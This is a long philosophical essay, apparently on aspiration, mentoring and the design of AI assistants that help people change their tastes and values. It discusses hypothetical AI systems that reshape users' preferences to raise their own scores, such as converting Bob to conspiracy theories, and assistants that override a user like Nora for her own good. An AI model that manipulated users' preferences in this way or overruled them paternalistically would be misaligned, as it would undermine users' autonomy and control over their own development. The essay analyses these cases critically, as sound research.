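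Callard doesn't want teachers to treat students as shoppers either. Her model is the best teacher she ever had, who stopped teaching a book once she knew it too well to be curious about what other people would say about it. In class the teacher stared at Callard while she spoke, and then often commanded, "Another sentence." Callard would panic because she had said everything she had to say, and then be surprised when another sentence came. The teacher never suggested what Callard should become. Callard felt she was holding herself to standards she was just beginning to recognise as her own.

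This is one former student's fond memory, and a student who never found the next sentence might remember the class differently. Still, it is a clear example of a teacher demanding an answer that the student then came up with.

### What a helper can supply

A helper who can't hand over a value can still give an aspirant several things that make it easier to acquire:

- An example. Somebody who loves music is evidence that there is something to love, and the aspirant can notice what they listen for and what annoys them.
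- Correction. A student who composes Greek prose needs a tutor to mark it, because she can't yet hear her own mistakes.
- Borrowed standards. Callard's teacher expected another sentence before Callard expected it of herself.
- Encouragement, which matters most in the dull months when the aspirant has little pleasure to go on.
- Temporary incentives, such as grades, deadlines and praise, which a good teacher hopes that the student will outgrow.

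The same person needn't supply all of these. Callard says that a university surrounds students with authorities in every subject, none of whom stands in for a parent. Professors help students who devote themselves to the professor's subject, and students can switch to another. Callard herself came to classics through physics. In UPJA's *A Conversation with Agnes Callard*, she says that mentoring and instruction can be useful but that advice generally isn't. That fits her view of aspirants, since advice mostly helps people who can already say what they are trying to do.

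Wolfson doubts that aspirants depend on others in any special way. A social climber learning to talk about wine also has to defer to other people's judgement, because it isn't up to him whether a wine has notes of blue plum. Someone who simply enjoys wine, and doesn't care whether her impressions match anyone else's, may do fine alone. Wolfson also mentions the boy in *The Karate Kid*, who waxes his teacher's car without seeing what this has to do with karate and has to trust that the teacher knows. Wolfson doesn't think such trust is peculiar to aspiration. If he is right, how much help a person needs would depend mainly on the activity.

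Wolfson is right that anyone in a practice with shared standards needs correction. The case for needing examples and borrowed standards is weaker. The social climber knows why he wants to pass as an expert, so he needs others only to tell him whether he passes. Jane also needs some sign that there is more in the music than she has heard. But a recording might give her that sign, as one might have for Paul Pena, the blues singer who taught himself throat singing. Mentors are probably a great help to most aspirants but not necessary for all of them.

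### Alcibiades and Socrates

Plato's *Symposium* describes an excellent mentor who made little difference. Alcibiades, a young politician, arrives drunk at a party and gives a speech about Socrates. He says that listening to Socrates makes him feel his life is no better than a slave's. He can't refute what Socrates tells him to do, but he returns to his old ways as soon as they part.

Alcibiades once tried to solve this problem by offering to sleep with Socrates if Socrates would teach him everything he knew. Socrates turned him down and suggested that in future they consider things together and do whatever seemed best to both of them. Alcibiades reports this suggestion, complains that they did not have sex that night, and changes the subject.

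On Callard's reading, which Wolfson sets out with quotations from her book, Alcibiades is an irrational aspirant. He has some idea of what Socrates would say to him and how shameful his choices will look in Socrates's company. He believes his deepest desires are misdirected, and he says nothing matters more to him than becoming the best man he can be. But he goes on pursuing honour as well as wisdom, and Callard holds him responsible for not aspiring hard enough. She doesn't blame Socrates, who could not have made Alcibiades virtuous.

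Wolfson objects that Alcibiades describes pursuing Socrates, not philosophy. The trade he proposed was a shortcut, and he sulked when Socrates invited him to do philosophy. Wolfson compares him to someone who knows only from other people that skiing is enjoyable. On this view, Alcibiades may just be a confused young man who wants two incompatible things, rather than an aspirant.

Alcibiades says that philosophy has bitten him in the soul like a snake, which gives Callard some support, but his behaviour favours Wolfson. On either reading, he treats wisdom as something that Socrates owns and could trade to him. He has Socrates as an example and as someone willing to correct him. He also judges himself by Socrates' standard and feels ashamed, but only while Socrates is present.

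Alcibiades' attachment to Socrates wasn't necessarily a mistake. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, two lovers' physical desire for each other starts them on the way to philosophy. Alcibiades complains that Socrates poses as young men's lover until they fall in love with him, and Wolfson suggests that Socrates may do this to lead them towards wisdom. If so, it didn't work on Alcibiades, whose interest never moved from Socrates to what Socrates cared about.

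### Knowledge that a helper can't hand over

Suppose Socrates could see that Alcibiades, after an afternoon of honest thought, would find he cared more about wisdom than applause. It isn't obvious why Socrates couldn't tell him so instead of leaving him to work it out.

Casey Doyle, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *Aiding self-knowledge* (2020) that people often talk to an expert partly because the expert is likely to know something about their minds that they don't. Experts usually share what they know by saying it, but people have to reach some kinds of self-knowledge for themselves. Doyle's explanation is that in some of these cases, the expert knows which attitudes the person *would* hold if they reflected in certain ways. Doyle calls this knowledge proleptic because it anticipates attitudes the person may not have yet. Self-knowledge can't be proleptic, so the expert can't pass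 this knowledge on to the person by telling them.

In the imagined case, Socrates tells Alcibiades what Alcibiades would conclude if he reflected, and Alcibiades believes him. Alcibiades has now learned a prediction about himself. He can repeat it, as he already repeats Socrates's arguments, without caring any more about wisdom than he did before. If he then reflects and does come to care more about wisdom, he will know this directly and won't have to take Socrates's word for it.

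Telling him might still be worthwhile if it prompted him to reflect, but a person who reveres an expert may reflect with the expert's answer already in mind and so arrive at it. The phrase "in certain ways" matters because someone who chooses how another person reflects can influence what that person concludes. Predictions about aspirants must be especially unreliable. Jane may need a year of listening before she has any attitude to discover, whereas Alcibiades needs an afternoon in this example.

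### The Michelangelo phenomenon

Psychologists have measured how romantic partners affect each other's efforts to change. In *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self*, Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) call this influence the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's description of his work as releasing a figure already in the stone. The figure stands for a person's ideal self, meaning the skills, traits and accomplishments they would ideally like to have. A good partner provides what the researchers call affirmation, which means seeing the person in a way that fits their ideal self and behaving in a way that brings it out.

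*The Michelangelo Phenomenon* (Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro, 2009), a review of this research, gives the example of Mary, who wants to be more sociable. At a dinner party, her partner John steers the conversation so that she tells one of her most charming stories. If things like this happen often enough, a temporary adjustment can become a lasting part of her character.

All four studies in the 1999 paper showed strong associations between how affirming people found their partners and how far they had moved towards their ideal selves. Drigotas (2002), in *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being*, studied people who were dating, replicated the earlier findings about relationships, and also found strong links with personal well-being.

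*The Part of Me That You Bring Out* (Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest figures. Its main project followed couples in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had recently moved in together, become engaged or married, or who planned to do so soon. Partners filled in questionnaires, and the researchers filmed them talking for six minutes about one of each person's ideals. Later the couples recruited friends to report on them and kept diaries for eight days. The table gives the link between affirmation and movement towards the ideal self as a standardised coefficient, where 0 means no link and values near 1 mean a very close one.

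| Participants | Measure | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 187 couples | Questionnaires | .26 |
| The same couples | Their own ratings of the filmed talks | .57 |
| The same couples | Trained coders' ratings of the talks | .60 |
| 274 people from the same project | Questionnaires | .37 |
| The same people | Eight-day diaries | .47 |
| 191 of their friends | Friends' questionnaires | .48 |
| 103 couples from the same project | Change over six months | .14 |
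| 69 students at Northwestern University | Change between fortnightly questionnaires | .11 |

The larger numbers come from people who judged both the affirmation and the movement. Someone happy in a relationship may give generous answers to both questions. When one partner reported the affirmation and the other reported the movement, the links fell to between .14 and .20. People's own reports of affirmation also agreed only weakly with coders' ratings (.11) and friends' reports (.16), although the coders had only six minutes of film to judge from.

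The wording of the questions adds to the problem. After the filmed talks, for example, people rated whether their partner "said and did things that helped me move closer to my goal", and then whether they had moved closer to it. Agreeing with the first statement almost commits a person to agreeing with the second.

The two studies of change over time are better evidence because they test whether affirmation predicts later progress, after accounting for the progress people had already reported. Both found small effects. These results make it less likely that partners simply praise people who are already doing well, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as a good year at work that improves both the relationship and the person's progress.

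The one experiment in the paper randomly assigned 160 people in Amsterdam to imagine different dating partners. Those who imagined someone with qualities they wanted for themselves expected more progress towards their ideals (about 5.3 versus 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 8). This result concerns expectations about an imagined stranger, and the researchers varied the stranger's qualities rather than how affirming the stranger was.

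Some of the details fit Callard's picture of a mentor. Partners who already had the qualities a person wanted tended to be more affirming, which suggests that a helper who is also an example has an advantage. Rusbult and colleagues compared six things a helpful partner might do. Believing in the person's potential, affirming them skillfully and challenging them each contributed independently to people's reported progress, and Callard's teacher seems to have done all three with two words.

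In their review, Rusbult and colleagues add that partners help by seeing people as they see themselves now. This is compatible with affirmation, and each makes its own contribution. A partner needs to understand who someone is now as well as who they want to become. For example, John can't do much to help Mary at the dinner party unless he knows she is shy.

The studies apply less directly to aspiration in the narrow sense. Participants listed ideals such as finishing a master's degree, directing a documentary and exercising more, most of which look like ambition or self-cultivation. One wanted to become closer to God, which might be aspiration. The researchers measured progress towards the listed ideals, which works for people who know what they want. But Jane's idea of a music lover is partly wrong, and a good helper might change that idea as well as help her towards it. Her measured progress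 could fall as she discovered how much further she had to go.

### When the partner has a different ideal

Rusbult and colleagues use the term "Pygmalion phenomenon" for what happens when someone treats a partner according to their own ideal self, regardless of who the partner wants to become. The name comes from the sculptor in Greek myth who carves a woman to suit his own taste and falls in love with the statue. For example, John would be a Pygmalion if he wanted to be an athlete and treated Mary as a budding athlete when she only wanted to learn Dutch. This differs from the better-known Pygmalion effect, in which teachers' high expectations improve their pupils' results.

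Their review reports that people whose partners behave this way tend to have lower personal well-being and worse relationships. The researchers conclude that foisting one's own ideals on somebody else is unwise, even if one believes one knows what is good for them. The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence in the review is thin. It gives no figures, and its supporting reference seems to be an unpublished study of married couples. The cause might also run the other way, since people in unhappy relationships may start wishing their partner were someone else.

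In one study, participants rated 25 traits on how desirable each was in general, how much it was part of their own ideal self, and how much their partner encouraged it. Encouragement of traits in a person's own ideal predicted movement towards that ideal, but encouragement of generally desirable traits did not add significantly to the prediction. If Mary wants to get fit, John will help her more by backing her exercise plan than by praising her taste in clothes.

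It is harder to tell when a teacher is behaving like Pygmalion. A music teacher has her own idea of what loving music means, and she would teach poorly if she deferred to Jane's daydream about walking into a concert hall. She can reasonably try to change Jane's ideal as long as she points to things in the music that Jane can listen for, and takes it seriously when Jane doesn't hear them. Mary can stop John by telling him she would rather learn Dutch, but Jane is in a weaker position because she has good reason to think her teacher is right when they disagree about music.

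## Models of acquired taste and a worked example of an assistant

A music teacher who disagrees with Jane can adjust her teaching from week to week, but someone designing software to help Jane has to decide in advance what counts as helping, usually by defining a score for the software to maximise. That requires a formal description of what happens when a person's tastes change. Economists have written such descriptions for decades, and computer scientists have more recently added some in which a machine influences the change.

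### Tastes that never change

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, reply that the listener's taste hasn't changed. In their theory, people want music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds this skill, which they call consumption capital. An experienced listener therefore gets more appreciation from an hour of music than a beginner does, and consumes more appreciation because it takes less time to produce.

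The effective price of a little more appreciation tonight is

w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour would produce, and A is the value of the time that tonight's practice will save later. Beginners have a low MP, so appreciation costs them a lot of time, but A can make the dull evenings worthwhile as an investment. The theory also implies that people have less reason to invest as they get older, because they have fewer years left in which to enjoy the returns.

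Stigler and Becker say that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They recommend it because economists who explain behaviour by a change of taste tend to stop looking for a further explanation. That is a fair point about method, but they extend it even to advertising, which they argue changes what people believe, rightly or wrongly, a product will do for them and leaves their tastes alone. An economist who followed them would have to say that an AI system that talked somebody into a new hobby had changed that person's beliefs but not their tastes.

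This is a good model of self-cultivation, because the listener cares about appreciation from the start and lacks only the skill to produce it. But Jane also has to acquire a value. Stigler and Becker also assume that tastes hardly differ between people, yet it is hard to believe that Brad and Jane want the same thing from music. Still, skill is surely part of what Jane lacks, since someone who can't yet hear four separate instruments misses much of a string quartet, whatever she values.

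### Choosing what will count

*Revealed deliberate preference change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2023) models preferences that can change, but only for a reason. It describes every option as a list of attributes, some of which matter to the person at a given time. Its main example is an employer who compares job candidates by education, experience and gender. If she notices that gender is affecting her decisions, she can make it irrelevant, and her ranking changes accordingly.

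The employer in this model has two kinds of preference. One ranks the candidates by whichever attributes currently count, and it never changes. The other, a meta-preference, ranks the sets of attributes she might allow to count, and it may reflect her morals, her social aims or her self-interest. From time to time she becomes aware of an attribute through education, conversation or introspection, and she can then choose whether it counts. She always picks the set she likes best of those available to her.

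Boissonnet and colleagues add a consistency condition, which makes the model testable. Once the employer has made gender irrelevant, she can't make it relevant again unless some other attribute has become relevant or irrelevant in the meantime. For example, she might start to take account of an affirmative action policy. If she went back and forth with nothing else changing, an observer could conclude that she wasn't deliberating.

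Suppose Jane's class makes her aware of how the players in a quartet answer one another, and she decides that this should count. The model includes preferences about what to prefer, which aspirants do seem to have and which Stigler and Becker leave out. But in the model, her decision is enough to make the interplay affect her choices from the next period on. In reality, Jane may have decided weeks ago that it should matter to her and still be bored by it. Her fixed ranking in the model also includes how much she will like the interplay once it counts, so she has nothing to learn about that. And the people in the model don't foresee that their preferences will change again, whereas Jane enrolled because she hoped hers would.

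The model suggests that the order in which a person discovers things can matter a great deal. Boissonnet and colleagues imagine two voters with identical preferences, who decide which considerations count so that their best option looks as good as possible. One watches a debate, comes to favour the candidate with stronger convictions, and then ignores the news that this candidate is corrupt. The other hears about the corruption first, decides that it matters, and still favours the opponent after watching the debate. Someone who chose what Jane heard about first might similarly influence what she came to prefer without arguing with her.

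### Thirty evenings with an assistant

Suppose a listener lets an AI assistant choose her music for 30 evenings. She usually plays pop but hopes to learn to love string quartets. The following numbers are invented and measure her enjoyment of an evening on a scale from 0 to 10.

- Pop gives her 5 every time.
- Quartets give her 1 the first time and 0.5 more for each earlier quartet evening, up to a limit of 9.
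- Ambient music gives her 5 on each of the first three ambient evenings and 10 on every one after that.

If the assistant plays the same kind of music throughout, her enjoyment adds up as follows.

| Music | Total after 8 evenings | After 17 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 40 | 85 | 150 |
| Quartets | 22 | 85 | 202 |
| Ambient | 65 | 155 | 285 |

A short-sighted assistant, which considers only tonight's enjoyment, will never play a quartet, because quartets start 4 points behind. Pop and ambient music tie at 5. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of what she already listens to, it plays pop for all 30 evenings. (If it tossed a coin instead, it would take six evenings on average to play ambient music three times, and after that it would play nothing else.)

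An assistant that maximises her total enjoyment plays ambient music from the first evening. It doesn't need to plan far ahead, since after four evenings the total is 25 points for ambient music and only 20 for pop. No mixture does better over the 30 evenings. The listener ends up devoted to ambient music, which she never aspired to love, even though the assistant did what its designers asked. Ambient music would also be the best choice under Stigler and Becker's theory. They would call both ambient music and quartets beneficial addictions, by which they mean only that consuming something now makes it more rewarding later.

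Only an assistant given the listener's aspiration as its goal plays quartets. After eight evenings she is 18 points worse off than if she had stayed with pop, and she catches up after 17 evenings. She finishes 52 points ahead of pop but 83 behind ambient music, so the totals would have given an assistant no reason to choose quartets if she hadn't mentioned them.

Giving the assistant a fixed goal also has a risk. Another listener's enjoyment of quartets might rise in the same way to 3 and then stay there. For the first five evenings, nobody could tell the two listeners apart by their enjoyment. The assistant keeps playing quartets, as instructed, so the second listener ends with 85 points instead of the 150 she would have had from pop.

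### Whose scores to add up

All these totals are valid only if a point means the same thing on every evening. That is a reasonable assumption if only the listener's skill improves, because she then judges all the music by one standard. But an aspirant is also changing what she thinks is good. By the time she gives the seventeenth evening a 9, she cares about quartets, which she didn't when she gave the first evening a 1.

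*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation. In the standard model of AI decision-making, a system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The same person may then score the same action differently at different times, so the designer has to decide which scores to use.

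In the example, three versions of the listener could each score one evening of each kind of music. These numbers are also invented, and the totals for 30 evenings are in brackets.

| Who is judging | Pop | Quartets | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener on the first evening | 5 (150) | 1 (30) | 5 (150) |
| The listener as a lover of quartets | 3 (90) | 9 (270) | 2 (60) |
| The listener as a lover of ambient music | 4 (120) | 1 (30) | 10 (300) |

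No choice of music comes out best for all three. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, and they compare eight rules that a designer might adopt. Several of the rules disagree here:

- If the first-evening listener judges everything, the assistant has no reason ever to play a quartet.
- If the listener judges everything as the person she has become by the end, the assistant can in effect choose its own judge. Pop would earn 150, quartets 270 and ambient music 300, so it plays ambient music. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, because people rate the answers after reading them.
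- If the lover of quartets judges everything, the assistant plays quartets. This is the rule for an assistant that treats the aspiration as its goal.
- A cautious rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows the assistant to depart from what would have happened without it only if no version of the person would be worse off by her own scores. If the listener would otherwise have played pop, then her first-evening self rules out quartets and the lover of quartets rules out ambient music. The assistant plays pop for a month.

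Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful.

They also show why a better formula might not help. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Beforehand, Bob scores this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he scores it at 100 and being left alone at −100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans for at least three rounds, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 30 it would get by leaving him alone. In another example with the same numbers, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the enjoyment scores for quartets and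 ambient music don't show which the listener hoped to love.

Even the comparison between 202 and 285 depends on how the scores of different selves convert into one another. Suppose lovers of ambient music are easily pleased. If a 10 from one of them is worth less than about 6.9 on the quartet lover's scale, quartets have the higher total. Her enjoyment alone can't determine the conversion rate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such totals require scores to be comparable between selves and to add up over time, and that scholars dispute both assumptions.

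The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving each self a weight and taking an average. With the numbers above, and leaving out the lover of ambient music, quartets beat pop if the first-evening listener gets less than 60 per cent of the weight. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward, but choosing the weights is still difficult. They add that a person who kept revising the weights could end up with inconsistent plans.

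An assistant would also need to know, before the lover of quartets exists, how she would score things. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from other people who are already in the relevant state, assuming that different people can share a state. Jane relies on music lovers in much the same way. But people love quartets in different ways, and an assistant that learned from the average enthusiast would steer Jane towards somebody else's taste.

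This model comes closer to aspiration than the economists' models do, because the standard of judgement can change. But it omits most of what the aspirant does herself. The AI acts and the person changes, and her own efforts are only implicit in the rules for how one state leads to another. Carroll and colleagues mention two further gaps. The model covers only selves that the person could become, although people may aspire to be someone they can never be. It also gives her no direct way to say which changes in her preferences she would welcome. They cite Callard only for denying that decisions to change oneself have a rational basis, and leave out her argument that the longer process is rational.

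### A listener who is still finding out

People sometimes need help to discover a taste they already have. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this problem. In a multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines, a player chooses again and again among options and learns what they pay only by trying them. Chan and colleagues add a robot that helps the player. In each round:

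1. The person asks for an option, based on her experience so far.
2. The robot hears the request and selects an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The robot never sees how much she liked it.

If the person knows what she likes and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can choose whatever she has asked for most often. That policy can fail badly with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she tries the better of two options, has a disappointing evening by chance, and goes back to the other. The robot infers that she prefers the worse option and keeps giving it to her, so she never finds out that she was wrong. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck like this forever.

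They also simulated people using five different learning strategies over 50 rounds, with four options that each paid either 1 or 0. Compared with no help, a robot with the right model of how the person learned raised the total reward for four of the five strategies, by between 0.60 and 3.75. A robot that wrongly assumed the person already knew her preferences lowered the total reward for four of the five, by as much as 3.95.

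The people who learned best alone weren't always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to stay with an option after a win and switch after a loss. It performs poorly without help, but the robot can tell from each choice whether the last round was a win or a loss, and with assistance the strategy came close to the best unassisted one. In a variant where the robot could act first or let the person choose, the robot learned to begin by trying all the options so that the person could form a view of them, much as a good introductory music course might. It then watched what she chose and settled on what seemed to be her favourite.

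The simulated people follow simple rules, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so we can learn little about real listeners from the exact figures. A more important limitation for aspiration is that each option's average reward stays the same however often the person tries it. If a robot tried quartets three times in the 30-evening example, those evenings would be worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the listener. She would then avoid quartets, and the robot would reasonably drop them. Three evenings of ambient music would mislead them both too, because it improves only on the fourth evening.

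More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions and keeps others. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask when an observer can infer what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. In their model, the learner gets better at pursuing a goal that stays the same. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the person already knows her goal, and the assistant has to work out which of about 10^400 possible goals it is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change in every round, but fixes the whole sequence before the first round, so the assistant can't affect it. None of these three models covers a person who comes to want something new partly because of the help she gets.

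Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus on that influence. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and they want designers to judge an AI system by how all of these develop over time. Their approach suits a listener who wants pop tonight and also wants to be someone who loves quartets. One of their tests is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. But the listener who has ended up with ambient music might endorse that too, so designers would still have to decide when to ask her.

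In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that scores and rankings are the wrong basis for such models. A ranking records that someone prefers one thing to another but not why, which makes it hard to tell progress from arbitrary change. They call for models that include people's reasons, though they admit that this work is still mostly theoretical. Boissonnet and colleagues partly do this, because an attribute can serve as a reason. The enjoyment scores in the example don't capture reasons, since they would rise in much the same way whether the listener had begun to hear how the viola answers the violin or had got used to having quartets on in the background.

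## Whether AI should serve the present self, the aspirational self or the work of changing

In the 30-evening example, only an assistant whose goal was the listener's aspiration ever played a quartet. This shows a designer how to get quartets played, but not whether the assistant should play one on an evening when the listener comes home tired and asks for pop.

The same conflict can arise for the woman who wants to become patient so that she can find out what her unhurried colleague enjoys about it. A month ago this woman, Nora, told an AI assistant about her goal. Tonight another colleague, Tom, has missed a deadline for the third time, and she asks the assistant to draft an angry message to him. The assistant could write it, because that is what she wants now. It could decline or write something gentler, because the person she hopes to become wouldn't send an angry message. Or it could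 try to help her get better at handling situations like this.

### The case for the present self

The argument for simply drafting the message has three premises:

1. Only the present Nora exists, so only she can give instructions.
2. Other people and machines easily misread what someone aspires to.
3. The costs of changing fall on her now.

The first premise is true, since a future Nora can't complain about the assistant or switch it off. But the present Nora asked for both the message and help with patience. People often tell others how to treat them later, as when someone asks a friend to stop them ordering a third drink. The premise rules out taking orders from an imaginary person, but it doesn't show that a real person's latest instruction always overrides her earlier one.

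In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang gives good grounds for the second premise. He points out that people's ideas of who they want to be may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, and rarely stay the same for long. But assistants can also misread present wishes. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that took a learner's early choices for settled preferences usually did more harm than good. The two mistakes differ mainly in how soon anybody notices them. Nora will see in the draft that the assistant has misjudged the message she wants, and correct it, but if it has the wrong idea of the patience she is after, it may push her towards meekness for months before she can tell. This is a reason to act on aspirations cautiously and check them often, but not to ignore them.

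To change, Nora has to hold back her irritation tonight, and any benefit goes to someone she may never become. But staying the same would also harm Tom tomorrow morning and Nora in a few years. Because she has to make the effort, she should decide when to stop. The assistant shouldn't assume from one angry request that she has already decided.

Present wishes may also be a poor guide for a more general reason. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build AI that supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. (The group includes researchers from several universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.) They observe that people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, so a system trained to satisfy preferences can work against its users' longer-term aims. Users also tend to rate replies more highly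 when those replies make judgements for them. Nora might rate every angry draft highly and be no more patient at the end of the year.

### The case for the aspirational self

Nora voluntarily asked for help becoming patient. An assistant that does whatever she wants in the moment defeats that request, because her impatient wishes are what she wanted help with. If the assistant also knows roughly what a patient Nora would do, it seems it should do what the patient Nora would want and not write the angry message.

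Nora still has control after asking for help, just as someone who hires a personal trainer can still end a workout early. She also only partly understands what she asked for, and after a month she may find that becoming more patient has made her less frank in ways she valued.

A momentary wish doesn't always defeat the request, either. Someone who wants to get to know quartets never will if they hear pop every evening, but they lose very little by hearing it on Fridays. One angry message needn't undo anything either, since Tom may deserve a sharp message and patient people sometimes write those too. The assistant would need some evidence that tonight's wish conflicts with the aspiration.

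The argument is weakest where it assumes that the assistant knows what a patient Nora would do. The aspirational self is Nora's current picture of the person she wants to become, and Jane's daydream about the concert hall shows how wrong such a picture can be. The assistant could serve the picture, including its mistakes, or correct it using what patient people generally do, but correcting it that way would mean serving an average of other people's patience.

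In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, called "coherent extrapolated volition". A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would aim at that. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish their programme from his partly because they don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. The same doubt applies to a single person. Nora might become patient in several ways, depending on whom she meets and what happens to her, and the assistant can't find out in advance which it will be.

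### Lang's way around the choice

Lang thinks a well-designed adviser never has to choose between the present self and the aspirational self, because its advice starts from the first and leads towards the second. It would hold two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be. If she asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered her, the adviser compares the models and gives whichever answer seems most likely to narrow the gap between them.

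Lang considers an example in which an adviser still seems to have to weigh a user's present comfort against the interests of her future self. The user aspires to lose 20 pounds, but not in a single month and by any means necessary. Lang answers that she has described her aspiration badly. A full description would include how she means to get there, such as losing the weight by Christmas through changes in diet and habits. The adviser would then have no competing interests to weigh, because the aspiration would already include how fast she wants to lose the weight and what she is willing to go through to lose it.

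In Nora's case, "I want to be more patient" doesn't tell the assistant what to do tonight. Suppose she had also said that she wants to become more patient with people at work over the next year, and that whenever she is about to write something in anger, the assistant should remind her of this once, ask what she wants to happen next, and then do as she says. The assistant would remind her, ask the question and, if she still wanted the message, draft it. As Lang predicts, it would not be taking the side of either her present self or her aspirational self.

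But this works only because Nora made the choice herself when she wrote the instruction. She decided that the assistant should remind her of her aspiration and ask a question, but not overrule her. Someone still had to choose between her present and aspirational selves, and Nora had the best right to do so. Her choosing on a calm afternoon is much better than leaving the choice to an assistant late at night.

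But an aspirant can't always write such an instruction. Losing weight is a clear goal, and the father who wants to stop frightening his children could list the messages he never wants to send them. Nora, though, can't yet say whether a patient person would overlook a third missed deadline, because that is part of what she hopes to learn. The less she understands the value she is trying to acquire, the more gaps her description will have, so Lang's solution works best for self-cultivators.

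She might also cancel her own rules, for example by telling the assistant tonight to forget the reminder because she now thinks the whole idea was naive. Lang allows that people can revise these rules like any other part of an aspiration, and concedes that a fuller description doesn't entirely avoid the problems caused by weakness of will. The assistant then has to judge whether she has changed her mind or is only angry, which is a version of what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem.

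### The case for the work of changing

Someone could also hold that the assistant shouldn't try to please either Nora, and should help with the work of getting from one to the other. This view rests on the following claims:

1. An aspirant's new value has to be her own achievement.
2. Help that does her work for her takes the achievement away.
3. An assistant can support her effort without replacing it.

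Lang takes the first claim from Callard and concludes that people can't delegate aspiring any more than they can delegate the decisions it involves. A critic may ask why it matters who did the work. If a pill made Nora calm and also let her see what her colleague sees in listening to people, she might gladly take it. The claim is true by definition, but that doesn't show that she should refuse the pill. Who does the work matters in practice because no such pill exists, and for now Nora can only find out what is good about listening to people by doing it. The father may not care how he becomes calm, so an assistant serving him would have less reason to insist on effort.

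The second claim depends on which work the assistant takes over. If it wrote Tom a kind message every time Nora was furious, and she sent each one without reading it, Tom would think she had changed, but she would have changed no more than Brad would by copying a friend's notes. If she compared the kind draft with the one in her head, and noticed that it began by asking Tom what had gone wrong, she could learn from it as she might from an example given by a good mentor. The assistant could also take over work that has nothing to do with patience, such as keeping her calendar, and Nora may lose her temper less as a result.

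Whether an assistant can support effort without replacing it depends partly on who decides where support ends. An assistant that made everything a little harder than necessary for Nora's own good would be as high-handed as one that refused to write the message. Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the assistant and the user settle apparent changes of aspiration by giving each other reasons. Lang describes this as a middle ground between docility and paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

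The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised language model tries to predict what the person has to decide. Lang replies that the objection applies only to an adviser that dictates what users' aspirations are or how they should act. Nora's assistant could tell her that it expects her to regret the message, and she could take that into account while making up her own mind. This is a fair reply as long as Nora treats the prediction as one consideration among others. Lang acknowledges that people often trust machines more than they should, and that a false claim about what someone values may become true because that person believes it.

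This answer suits aspirants best of the three, but it depends on the other two. An assistant can't support Nora's work without some idea of what she is working towards, so it still needs her picture of the aspirational self, which it should treat as a draft. It also shouldn't support that work unless she agrees, so her present self must still make the final decision about whether to continue.

### What a stated aspiration permits

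Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals or enforces them on the users' behalf. A reminder to be patient could be either, depending on whether Nora asked for it or her employer switched it on. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people may want a system that just follows instructions, but they insist that others must be able to choose one that supports their long-term development.

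Imposition can also come from good intentions. A developer who wants an assistant to promote well-being needs some idea of what well-being is, and philosophers disagree about that. If it is pleasure, the assistant should probably have played the listener ambient music. If it is getting what one wants, including the desires one wishes one had, then her hope of loving quartets counts for a great deal. Others think some things are good for people whether or not they want them, or that a good life consists in developing virtues, in which case the assistant might encourage Nora to be patient even if she had never mentioned patience. Laukkonen and colleagues don't want developers to build in any one of these theories. They warn that a system with hidden values can push people towards a narrow set of ends while its makers call it kindness.

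Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that authorised guidance, which they call "scaffolded autonomy", is like seeing a doctor or a lawyer. Clients want somebody else's knowledge and judgement, but they keep the final choice. The comparison doesn't quite fit Nora, because a patient with a broken wrist knows what a working wrist is like, whereas she is authorising help towards something she only half understands. Lang adds that users may find it hard to foresee how an assistant will behave once it has adapted to them. Nora's consent still counts, because she can agree to one step, see what it is like and then agree to another, but a single agreement at the start can't justify letting the assistant steer her for a year.

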